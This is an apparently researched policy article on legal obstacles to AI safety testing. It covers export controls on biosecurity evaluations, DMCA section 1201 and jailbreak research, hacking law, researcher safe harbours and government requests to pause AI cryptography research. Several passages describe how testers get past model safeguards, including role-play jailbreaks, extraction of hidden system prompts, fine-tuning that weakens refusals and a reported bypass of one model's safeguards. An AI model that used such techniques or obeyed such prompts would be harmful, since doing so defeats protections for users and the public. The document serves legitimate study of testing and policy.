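Neither set of rules covers public information. Under the EAR, information counts as published once anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction, and posting it on an open website is enough. The ITAR recognize fewer channels of publication, including bookshops, public libraries, patents and open conferences. Both also exclude fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish.

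Confidential test results do not qualify, because the company does not intend to publish them. They still do not qualify if the company hires a university under a contract that requires secrecy. Berkeley Lab tells its researchers that signing a confidentiality agreement, or letting a sponsor decide which results they may publish, brings the research under export control. Outside evaluators usually sign a confidentiality agreement before they see an unreleased model.

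A company could still argue, correctly for many answers, that its model had merely repeated public facts, but the argument fails when the model combines those facts into something new. Just Security adds that some training data may count as published under the EAR but not under the ITAR, and that a reply to one user is not a publication, even if the chatbot is open to everyone. The point about combining facts matters most for testing. Textbook questions will mostly produce textbook answers, which are not controlled, but a test of whether a model can design something new is meant to elicit answers that the exclusions do not cover.

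Under the EAR's exclusion for published information, a company that posted a transcript on an open website would take the information outside the regulations, while a company that emailed it to one trusted expert in South Africa might need a licence. The exclusion doesn't help safety testers who have good reason to keep their results secret, and no responsible company would publish a recipe for a pathogen to avoid applying for a licence. The ITAR do not make it as easy to escape regulation by publishing.

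### One evaluation, several passports

Suppose a developer in San Francisco wants to test whether its new model could help someone produce a pathogen and turn it into a weapon. Its American staff work with a Canadian employee on a work visa, who writes prompts, and a British contractor in London, who scores the answers. The team also wants to bring in a South African specialist in an unusual disease. Canada and Britain, but not South Africa, belong to the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate their controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

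If only Americans see the model's answers, nothing has been exported. The Canadian tester's prompts are not a problem either if she writes them from her own knowledge, because the information is going to Americans. The problem starts when she reads the model's replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS does not treat merely potential access as a release of technology. Giving her a password is therefore probably not an export, but letting her read a page of controlled instructions probably is.

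Because Canada is in the Australia Group, the company needs no licence under the EAR to tell a Canadian how to produce most listed pathogens and toxins. The exceptions are ricin and saxitoxin, a nerve poison. Under BIS's *Part 742*, information on producing either toxin needs a licence for every country, including Canada and Britain. Bloomfield and colleagues chose ricin as their example for a Canadian prompt writer, and it is an obvious subject for a safety test.

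If the reply explains how to weaponise a pathogen, the ITAR may apply, in which case the company would need the State Department's authorisation to show it to a foreign tester. The ITAR have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but Bloomfield and colleagues report that these exclude information about biological agents.

The company then sends the prompts and replies to London for scoring. This is an ordinary export because the information leaves the country, but the results are the same as for the Canadian. The State Department has relaxed the ITAR for Britain and Australia, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact. According to DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026), it completed that change on 30 December 2025, a few weeks after Bloomfield and colleagues described the gap for biology. If the contractor shows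 the replies to a colleague in London who is not British, that would be a "deemed re-export" under Berkeley Lab's guidance, so the company needs to know the colleague's nationality too.

A government tester might not need a licence. The EAR contain an exception for foreign agencies that work on biodefence with the United States or an allied government, provided the information is for official use. UK AISI might qualify, but a private contractor would not.

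The South African specialist needs a licence from BIS for almost any unpublished information on producing a listed pathogen. BIS decides case by case whether an export would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons. It considers the purpose, the country's record, the reliability of the people involved and whether they can store the material safely. A well-run safety test ought to do well on these criteria. BIS would apply a policy of denial to a Russian specialist and an additional review to a Chinese one.

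| Who sees an unpublished answer | Producing most listed pathogens and toxins (EAR) | Producing ricin or saxitoxin (EAR) | Weaponising a pathogen (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American staff | No licence | No licence | No authorisation |
| Canadian prompt writer on a work visa | No licence | Commerce licence | State authorisation |
| British contractor | No licence | Commerce licence | State authorisation |
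| South African specialist | Commerce licence | Commerce licence | State authorisation |

A first licence from either department can take a month or more, which is often longer than the whole evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* cites an April 2026 survey in which exporters reported growing delays. If the specialist needs to see replies about both producing and weaponising the pathogen, the company may have to apply to two departments with different procedures.

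A multi-year licence would suit the Canadian and British contractors, but it would help less when the company hires an expert because the model has just done something unexpected. The company also has to describe the information in advance, without knowing what the model will write.

The American staff could read every reply first and pass on only those that are not export-controlled. That would protect the company, but the specialist would never see the replies she was hired to judge. NNSA's experts solved a similar problem by doing all the marking inside the classified system. A private company has no equivalent system, and an American who knows the disease equally well may not exist or may not be available.

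### Could a tester be "assisting" a weapon?

The EAR also forbid "US persons" to support the development, production or use of biological weapons anywhere in the world without authorisation, whether or not they pass on any information. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, "support" includes any service that may assist or benefit such work. The rule applies even if all the information involved is public, so the exclusion for published material does not help.

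For this purpose, a "US person" includes anyone in the United States. The Canadian prompt writer therefore counts as a US person when she types a prompt, even though she counts as a foreigner when she reads the model's reply.

Bloomfield and colleagues consider an American who persuades a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for a weapon. They think the rule should not apply, because testing an AI system is not developing a weapon, but they want BIS to confirm this because they worry that fear of prison will deter researchers. Their reading seems the better one, since the rule concerns help with weapons work and nobody involved in an ordinary evaluation is trying to make a weapon. A tester who asks short questions and stores the replies securely faces little legal risk.

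Some tests come closer to what the rules prohibit. In the multistep evaluations that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, the model designs a pathogen's genetic sequence and writes a matching laboratory protocol. If the results were accurate, the team would have produced something a weapon maker could use, even though the team's purpose is the opposite. CSET adds that, under related rules, "knowledge" of a weapons use includes being aware that it is highly probable, and that people cannot protect themselves by deliberately avoiding the facts. BIS may also notify a person that an activity could involve a prohibited use, after which the person needs a licence to continue.

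Similarly, under the ITAR, an American expert who teaches the British contractor to recognise a workable method of weaponising anthrax might be providing a defence service, even if the method came from the model.

### Is a model's reply an export?

If showing a chatbot's reply to a foreign colleague is an export, then giving the same reply directly to a user in another country may be one too, and chatbots could do this on a much larger scale.

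Just Security argues that a model's output can be controlled information, because the regulations define such information by its content, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it. The article reports a test by the Law Reform Institute, where two of Bloomfield's co-authors, Khawam and Schnabel, work. The institute and an expert who had previously classified weapons information for the State Department asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without trying to bypass any safeguards. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one category of weapon.

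The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept, and they did not build anything to check whether the information was correct. The test therefore shows that the models would write about controlled subjects in the level of detail that the controls cover, but it does not show that a weapons engineer could rely on the answers. The researchers kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone get around the controls.

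A Just Security article considers the company that runs the model to be the exporter, because it decides who gets access. Civil liability under export control laws is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model. Yet a company cannot classify each reply as the model writes it or verify each user's nationality. For staff who use unreleased models that lack safeguards, the article recommends what universities and weapons laboratories already do: log access, screen personnel, train them in the rules and audit the results.

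In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and treated access to a model as an export in itself. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassey, had told officials that an Amazon researcher had found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable 5, which might help people carry out cyber attacks. On 12 June the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to Fable 5 or its more restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and switched both models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

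The licence requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. A reported weakness in the model's safeguards had led to an order that barred the company's foreign safety staff from working on those safeguards without a licence. On 26 June Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, along with a list of trusted partners and their foreign staff. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, although the reported weakness was in Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

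Lawyers doubted that the department had this power. Mayer Brown notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked it. Harvard Law Review compares a chatbot with ordinary software. Showing a foreigner in the United States a program's human-readable source code is a deemed export, but giving them the finished program is not, even though a skilled engineer could work back from the program to the source code. A chatbot user sees even less of the underlying technology than someone who has the finished program.

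Commerce could reply that users can train a rival model on a large number of a chatbot's answers. It could also have based its letter on the theory in Just Security's article that particular answers are controlled information. According to an article in Lawfare, this is arguable for answers that would help with cyber attacks. But the letter named the models, not any type of answer. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

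If only particular answers are exports, a foreign tester needs a licence only for some weapons questions and can freely check a model's arithmetic or politeness. If access itself is the export, the same tester may need a licence to log in. The June letter shows that a company's plans for foreign testers can become unlawful in an afternoon, but it lasted 18 days and applied to one company, so it is weak evidence of how Commerce will treat testers in general.

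### The case for an exception

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that rules meant to prevent biological weapons may be making such weapons more likely. A company with foreign experts and a release date can delay the product, test with only Americans, or take the legal risk. They expect competition to discourage delay. Some companies will accept a weaker test, and others may test less, so a dangerous ability is more likely to reach the public unnoticed.

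The reasoning is sound, but they give little evidence of how often this happens and do not identify an evaluation that a company cancelled or cut short for this reason. By their own account, the EAR already allow much of the work with experts from most Western allies, and many of the foreigners they have in mind are Canadian, British or European. The burden falls mainly on questions about weaponisation, on a couple of toxins and on experts from other countries. The problem is smaller than the general claim suggests, though it is hard to test for weapons capabilities without asking about weaponisation.

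Their best evidence that export controls concern companies is a letter to the White House of 27 October 2025, in which Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, listed the controls among the "regulatory roadblocks" to safety testing. He asked that BIS and DDTC either issue general authorisations for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other sensitive subjects or confirm that companies needed none, so that "vetted personnel" could do the work without a long wait for a licence.

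Lehane did not say who would do the vetting, or whether nationality would still matter. In the same letter, he asked the Justice Department to give companies immunity for testing whether models produce child abuse material. He proposed that companies use protocols cleared in advance by a specialist unit of the department or a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI did not propose an equivalent check for weapons testing.

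Bloomfield and colleagues propose a tighter approach. Both agencies would first publish guidance. In it, they would explain which existing licences suit an evaluation, promise decisions within a fixed time, and confirm that genuine testing does not break the rule on assisting weapons work. They would then create a licence exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR, so that approved organisations could work with foreign specialists without applying each time. These organisations would have to screen staff, submit to audits and keep records for the government to inspect. They might also have to follow set biosecurity procedures and admit only people from specified low-risk countries.

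The exception would also cover repairing a model's safeguards, which can require engineers to see the dangerous replies. Bloomfield and colleagues want the agencies to address chemical, radiological and nuclear testing at the same time, since companies usually run these tests together.

In the San Francisco example, this would remove most of the delay for the Canadian and the British contractor. It might not help the South African specialist, because her country might not be on the list. The company would then still need a licence for her, unless the agencies judged risk by the individual rather than by nationality.

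### Reasons to be careful

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that export controls may also encourage testing. If a company is responsible when its public chatbot gives controlled information to foreigners, it has a reason to find out beforehand whether the chatbot will. A broad exemption for AI companies would weaken that incentive. An exemption limited to evaluations need not do so, because it could cover replies shown to testers while leaving the company liable for showing the same replies to the public.

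It is hard to say how strong this incentive is in practice. A company that tests its product may discover past violations, and some lawyers would prefer not to know. Strict liability strengthens the incentive to test, since ignorance does not excuse a company from a civil penalty. But the threat of a penalty depends on enforcement, and Just Security complained that neither agency had even explained how the rules apply to a model's replies.

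Evaluations also call for caution because they produce more than the model's raw output. Experts mark the errors and identify which steps would work. The resulting transcript is more useful to a weapon maker than the chatbot is, and anyone who reads it will remember some of it. An audit a year later could find that somebody broke the rules, but it could not undo the disclosure. The State Department evidently takes information about biological agents seriously, since it excluded such information from exemptions it gave to America's closest allies.

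Nationality is a poor guide to who will leak controlled information, though. In R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a critic of the June letter observes that the letter did not stop an American from questioning the model and sending the replies abroad. Export law does not require a company to screen its American testers, and a vetted Briton is probably a smaller risk than an unvetted American. If the agencies required screening for everyone on the team, the proposed exception would be stricter than the present rules in that respect.

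The company would do much of the screening itself while hurrying to release a product. That is a good argument for having the government approve the organisations and check their records, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, and an argument against the looser version in OpenAI's letter.

### Still no guidance

Neither BIS nor DDTC appears to have issued guidance or an exception for AI evaluations by early December 2026, more than a year after OpenAI's letter. Both have acted on related subjects, with the State Department finishing its AUKUS exemption and Commerce writing its letters to Anthropic.

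BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in November, covers remote access to chips but not to models. It requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. BIS also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. That rule would have controlled the trained parameters of the most capable models.

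Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds so that every developer would know which models concern the agency. That would help with access to the models, but testers would still need to know which replies they could share. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the government does not publish its private letters to companies, so other companies cannot learn from them what it considers dangerous. They know about the letter to Anthropic only because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy.

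## Anti-circumvention law: researchers who get past a model's safeguards

Anti-circumvention law depends on how a tester got a result, while the laws on abuse images, nuclear secrets, pathogens and exports mostly depend on what the tester makes, learns or passes on. If a researcher tricks a chatbot into writing a racist joke, American law doesn't forbid anyone to own the joke. But the developer trained the chatbot to refuse, and getting past a technical barrier can break section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act even when the result is harmless.

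In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered whether AI researchers needed an exemption from section 1201. It recommended against one, mainly because it thought the usual ways of testing a chatbot do not break that law. In its view, the real obstacle was the companies' power to close researchers' accounts, which a copyright exemption could not limit.

### Locks and permission to break them

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 to protect the technical locks that copyright owners put on their works, such as the encryption on a film disc. Copying the film without permission was already illegal, and section 1201 generally made it illegal to break the lock as well. The copyright owner can sue. A wilful breach for commercial advantage or private financial gain is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence.

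The ban applies to software as well as films, because computer programs are also copyrighted works. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investor newsletter, gives the example of a hospital that may break the law if it bypasses a software lock to repair an MRI scanner it owns. Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the Act and set up a procedure for adding temporary ones.

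Every three years, anyone may petition for an exemption. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, then makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. According to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), petitioners must prove that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses of a particular class of works over the next three years. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended more than two dozen.

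One of these covers "good-faith security research" on computer programs. A researcher may bypass the locks on a device they lawfully acquired, or on a computer system if its owner or operator agrees. This suits someone who buys a smart doorbell and takes it apart to look for flaws, but it is less useful to someone testing a chatbot on the developer's servers, who would need the developer's agreement. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's racist answers count as a security flaw.

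### A petition about bias

Jonathan Weiss petitioned in 2023 for an exemption for people who research bias in generative AI models. He submitted no opening comment and did not take part in the hearings, so others made most of the case. They included HackerOne, which runs schemes that reward people for reporting software flaws; the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers; a policy company called OpenPolicy; and a group of academics that included Longpre. These supporters widened the request from bias to "trustworthiness", which covered discrimination, copyright infringement and most kinds of harmful output.

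One of the Hacking Policy Council's examples was testing whether a system would produce synthetic child abuse material. An exemption from section 1201 would not have made that test legal, because the criminal law on the images would still have applied.

The Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024 to stress the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI. Senator Mark Warner sent a similar letter in May.

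The opponents were ACT, which represents app developers; the bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners. They pointed out that manufacturers were building AI into televisions and disc players, so an exemption for any machine running AI might let people break the protection on films and claim it was research. They said that the supporters had not identified a lock they needed to break, and that their real complaint was about terms of service. They also thought it was too early to make rules for such a new technology.

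The supporters' draft covered programs on any device "on which an AI system operates". The Register narrowed it to generative AI systems that companies run online, because all the evidence of difficulty concerned services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. People who download an open-weight model and test it on their own computers had reported no trouble.

The draft also had a simpler flaw. It repeated the security exemption's condition that researchers working on somebody else's system must have authorisation from its owner or operator. A researcher would therefore qualify for the exemption to test ChatGPT only with OpenAI's permission, which would make the exemption unnecessary.

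### Why testing a chatbot is not picking a lock

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) contains the Register's full reasoning. Under the Act, a technical measure controls access to a work if people ordinarily have to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to get in. Circumventing the measure means decrypting, bypassing, removing or disabling it, or doing something similar, without that authority. The Register therefore asked whether each barrier researchers met controlled access in this sense, and whether the researchers circumvented it.

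A password is plainly a lock, and someone who hacked a login system could violate section 1201. But the researchers described only opening a new account or borrowing a colleague's after a company banned them. Most district courts to consider the question have held that logging in with valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the person was not supposed to have them. The login system checks the password and lets the user in, as designed.

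AI companies also limit how many requests a user may send in a given period. The Register did not think these limits were a lock, because a user can get past them by waiting, without supplying anything. Researchers often program their software to pause for longer each time it reaches the limit, which is closer to obeying the rule than to breaking it, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this. Some may spread their requests over several internet addresses. The Register doubted that this was circumvention either, though she had little evidence about it. She cited a case in which a court rejected a similar claim by a website that had blocked traffic from certain internet providers but stayed open to everyone else.

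The most important barriers for safety testing are the safeguards. Some are separate programs that screen the user's prompts and the model's replies. Developers also add hidden instructions to each conversation and train the model to avoid harmful answers. The Register concluded that none of these controls access to a work, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts will get an answer without a key. Safeguards also make mistakes. In a test of 200 requests that she cited, a set of filters blocked 97 to 99 per cent of the harmful ones but also 2 to 5 per cent of the helpful ones.

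People who test safeguards often write "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer a question it would normally refuse, for instance by setting the question inside a role-play. The Register saw no sign that the system handles such a prompt differently from any other. The prompt defeats the purpose of the safeguard without switching it off. She took a similar view of retraining a model on new examples. Experiments had found that this can weaken its safeguards even when nobody intends it to, so it is hard to call them an effective lock.

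She also wondered whether a chatbot's users access a copyrighted work at all. The courts had not settled whether copyright protects AI models, and users may reach only a program that passes messages to and from the model. She left the question open because she did not need to answer it.

NTIA agreed with the Register about accounts and usage limits but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. Developers write a "system prompt", hidden instructions for the model, and may train the model not to reveal it. NTIA thought that a researcher who used a jailbreak to extract these instructions would be circumventing a technical measure. Of the techniques considered, this is the most likely to be a violation, because the system prompt is an existing text that somebody tried to keep private, unlike a racist joke that a jailbreak gets the model to write. Still, training a model not to repeat its instructions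 does not work like a password, and a court might well prefer the Register's view.

### Why the petition failed

The supporters showed that researchers had run into trouble, but not that section 1201 had caused it. One team testing jailbreaks on several chatbots left Baidu's Ernie out of the main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. Midjourney twice banned an author who was studying how its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, but Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept his subscription fees.

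The Register accepted that account controls had hindered the research, though an exemption would not have reopened any accounts. Baidu's critics had not said they would have bypassed its controls if the law had allowed it, and she found no evidence that Midjourney had threatened the author with a section 1201 claim. Other researchers had tested jailbreaks on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without reporting any such difficulty.

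Supporters also argued that fear of being sued deters researchers. The Register replied that they had not named any project that anyone had dropped because of section 1201. She said petitioners do not always need to produce a threatening letter, but that concrete examples mattered here because she doubted a lawsuit would succeed.

This standard is hard to meet because researchers who drop an idea on a lawyer's advice seldom publish that fact. NTIA was more willing than the Register to believe academics who said that section 1201 itself deterred them, apart from the risk of losing their accounts. But the Register's point about causation is hard to rebut, because the three-yearly procedure can only lift the ban in section 1201, which would not help anyone if that ban does not apply.

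NTIA wanted to grant the exemption without requiring the system owner's consent. The Register considered this a "dramatic expansion" because earlier exemptions covered devices and works that people had lawfully acquired or could lawfully use. She would have had to consider the risk of abuse and the cost to companies of answering thousands of unwanted requests, which might have made them less able to offer free or cheap services. These are reasonable concerns, although a good-faith tester costs the company no more than any other heavy user.

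As a fallback, NTIA asked the Register of Copyrights to read the existing security exemption as covering at least some trustworthiness research, arguing that biased output could be a security flaw. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to extend that exemption. The Librarian of Congress adopted the final rules on 28 October 2024 without an exemption for AI research. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported the Office's explanation that the denial concerned the scope of section 1201, not the merits of the research.

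### A partial win

The supporters had some reason to call this a partial win, because the Register of Copyrights had concluded that they probably did not need the exemption they had requested. The U.S. Copyright Office also found that the research was valuable and that any copying involved was probably lawful. A company that sued a researcher under section 1201 for writing a jailbreak would have to explain to the judge why the Register was wrong.

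In one respect the refusal is better for researchers than the exemption would have been. An exemption for "good-faith" research would have invited arguments about who was acting in good faith, and might have suggested that everyone else was breaking the law. The Register gave this as one of her reasons for refusing. Her reading of the statute protects journalists, rival companies and curious teenagers as much as professors. It also protects people with bad motives, whom other laws will have to stop.

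But a court may disagree with the Register's reading. She repeatedly limited it to the evidence before her and said in a footnote that she was not approving of researchers who open new accounts to break a company's rules. A cautious university lawyer would still prefer an exemption written into the regulations. Congress could go further and write a permanent exemption, and the Register suggested it might wish to act on AI research.

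### Hacking law and the 2022 policy

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access one has, and it lets victims sue. Researchers long worried that breaking a website's terms of service might violate the Act. The Supreme Court made that much less likely in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), when it held that a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search had not violated the statute.

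In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. It took its definition of such research largely from the Copyright Office's security exemption. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the findings mainly to make such systems or their users safer. HackerOne's guidance uses the same concept and gives research done for extortion as an example of bad faith.

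This policy gives AI testers less assurance than traditional security researchers. A way to steal other users' conversations from a chatbot is clearly a security flaw, but a chatbot's tendency to give women worse medical advice may not count as one. The policy also does not stop the company from suing, or a state prosecutor from using the state's own hacking law.

Opening a new account after a ban is riskier under hacking law than under section 1201. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to violate the federal hacking statute. But it found that Power Ventures had violated the statute by continuing to collect data from Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. An AI company that bans a researcher in writing could argue that it has withdrawn its authorisation in the same way. The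 Register could not address this risk, because her exemptions apply only to section 1201.

British researchers have had less protection. At the end of 2025 the Computer Misuse Act 1990, Britain's main hacking law, still had no defence for good-faith security research. That December the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they met certain safeguards. Unless it was worded broadly, such a defence would raise the same question as in America, whether a chatbot's bad advice is a vulnerability.

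### Closed accounts

An AI company can stop a test without suing anyone. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that the companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. A ban can cover a person's email address, internet address and credit card, sometimes with no chance of appeal. Researchers may use the same account for all their other work on AI, so a ban over one risky experiment can interrupt that work too.

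Companies also control testing in less visible ways. The academics told the U.S. Copyright Office that a developer may change a model without notice during a test, limit how much use a researcher can buy, or withdraw the detailed numerical output that some methods need. Sometimes the developer does not reveal which model the researcher is using. A researcher may therefore be unable to repeat an experiment a month later, even with a working account.

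Longpre and colleagues proposed a voluntary safe harbour that combined a legal promise not to sue with a technical promise not to suspend accounts. They argued that the legal promise was not enough without the technical one, and the Register used that argument against the petition.

The technical promise is harder to keep because a researcher testing whether a chatbot will help with fraud sends much the same messages as a fraudster, and the company's automated systems cannot detect motives. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent organisations, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. Advance vetting would let the company recognise a tester's account and leave it open, and an outside organisation would be less tempted than the company to turn away the company's critics. But it would exclude people who stumble on a flaw,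 and somebody would have to pay for it. An appeal is available to everyone, but a researcher could lose weeks waiting for the result while the company replaces the model.

### Who has promised what

HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January, building on its 2022 scheme for security research. Organisations can adopt its standard terms instead of writing their own. The AI safe harbor covers people who study AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as conventional security flaws. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, described it to CyberScoop as an extension of protections like the Justice Department's.

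The announcement describes the framework as giving researchers "clear authorization" as well as legal protection. Authorisation matters because both section 1201 and the hacking statute depend on whether the owner authorised the conduct. If the company only promises not to sue, prosecutors can still bring charges. If it authorises the test beforehand, there is probably no violation to prosecute, as long as the researcher stays within the terms.

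Researchers and companies can still dispute what counts as good faith. HackerOne advises security researchers to ask before doing anything borderline, and tells both sides to look to common best practice if they disagree. That is fairer than giving the company the final say, as Meta's and Anthropic's earlier policies did. But HackerOne does not name anyone to settle the dispute, so a suspended researcher may have nobody to appeal to except the company.

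It is unclear which AI developers have adopted HackerOne's framework, so researchers should check each company's terms before starting. Even a generous safe harbour cannot authorise a tester to create abuse images or show controlled information to a foreign colleague. But for tests of bias, deception or bad medical advice, the company's permission may be all the researcher needs.

### The next round

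The U.S. Copyright Office is working on the next set of exemptions, which will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which must go through the full procedure again. The security exemption should therefore continue unchanged.

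The Office has grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Gayed names six, including captioning, smart televisions and repair, and none of the six concerns AI research. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' comments on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March, with hearings in the spring.

Researchers who build AI models have a clearer answer than those who test them. According to Gayed, the Office confirmed in October 2026 that an existing exemption for academic text and data mining permits breaking locks to compile training data. The exemption applies only to researchers at nonprofit institutions and has other limits. A university team may therefore have written permission to break the lock on a collection of e-books to train a model, while a team that jailbreaks a chatbot must rely on the Register's view that doing so breaks no lock.

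Anyone who reopens the question of AI testing will need better evidence than supporters had in 2024, starting with a real project that section 1201 stopped. They might do better with physical products than with chatbots. If a manufacturer encrypts the AI model inside a toy or a household robot, a researcher may have to decrypt the model to examine it directly, which the Act expressly counts as circumvention. The toy's owner could rely on the security exemption to look for ways strangers might take control of it, but it is much less certain that the owner could decrypt the model to find out whether the toy gives children dangerous advice.

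## Restriction by request: cryptography and British access to American models

Section 1201 and the other laws described so far have published texts that lawyers can argue about. In the autumn of 2026 the US government twice restricted the probing of frontier models by asking the developers. It reportedly asked them to pause codebreaking research, and to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Officials cited no statute in public for either request, and the public learned of both from the press.

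### What the models found

Encryption scrambles data so that only somebody with the right key can read it. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Usually nobody has proved that a quick solution doesn't exist, so cryptographers come to trust a system by trying for years to break it and failing. AI models are now good enough at mathematics to help with these attempts.

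On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the first significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The second worked on a version of AES that uses fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher, which is the most widely used of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

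Outsiders could check this work. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could watch it recover keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up and harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

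Anthropic published four more papers on 30 November, about lattices, the mathematics behind the main quantum-resistant standards. One described a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack did not break the US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant encryption. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

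The government was alarmed by different findings, which nobody has published. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards. They did not name an algorithm. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios column, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

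The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two government notices of 2 December that describe the danger differently. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, NSA and two more federal bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Both could be true of a serious flaw that is still impractical to exploit. Outsiders could judge the danger for HAWK and the lattice papers, but they cannot do so here because they do not know which algorithm is weak or how the attack works.

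### The request to pause

The companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The administration then asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

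On 30 November The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had recently paused work on potential breakthroughs in cryptography. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to stop. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the companies were to halt the research and confine any further work to a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with the agency. A Reuters report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google's cryptography research had also nearly stopped in November. One of Reuters' two anonymous sources said that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October.

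The joint statement announced no pause. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement is consistent with the press reports, but VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic published its lattice papers during the reported pause, though it may have finished that research earlier, or the request may not have covered it.

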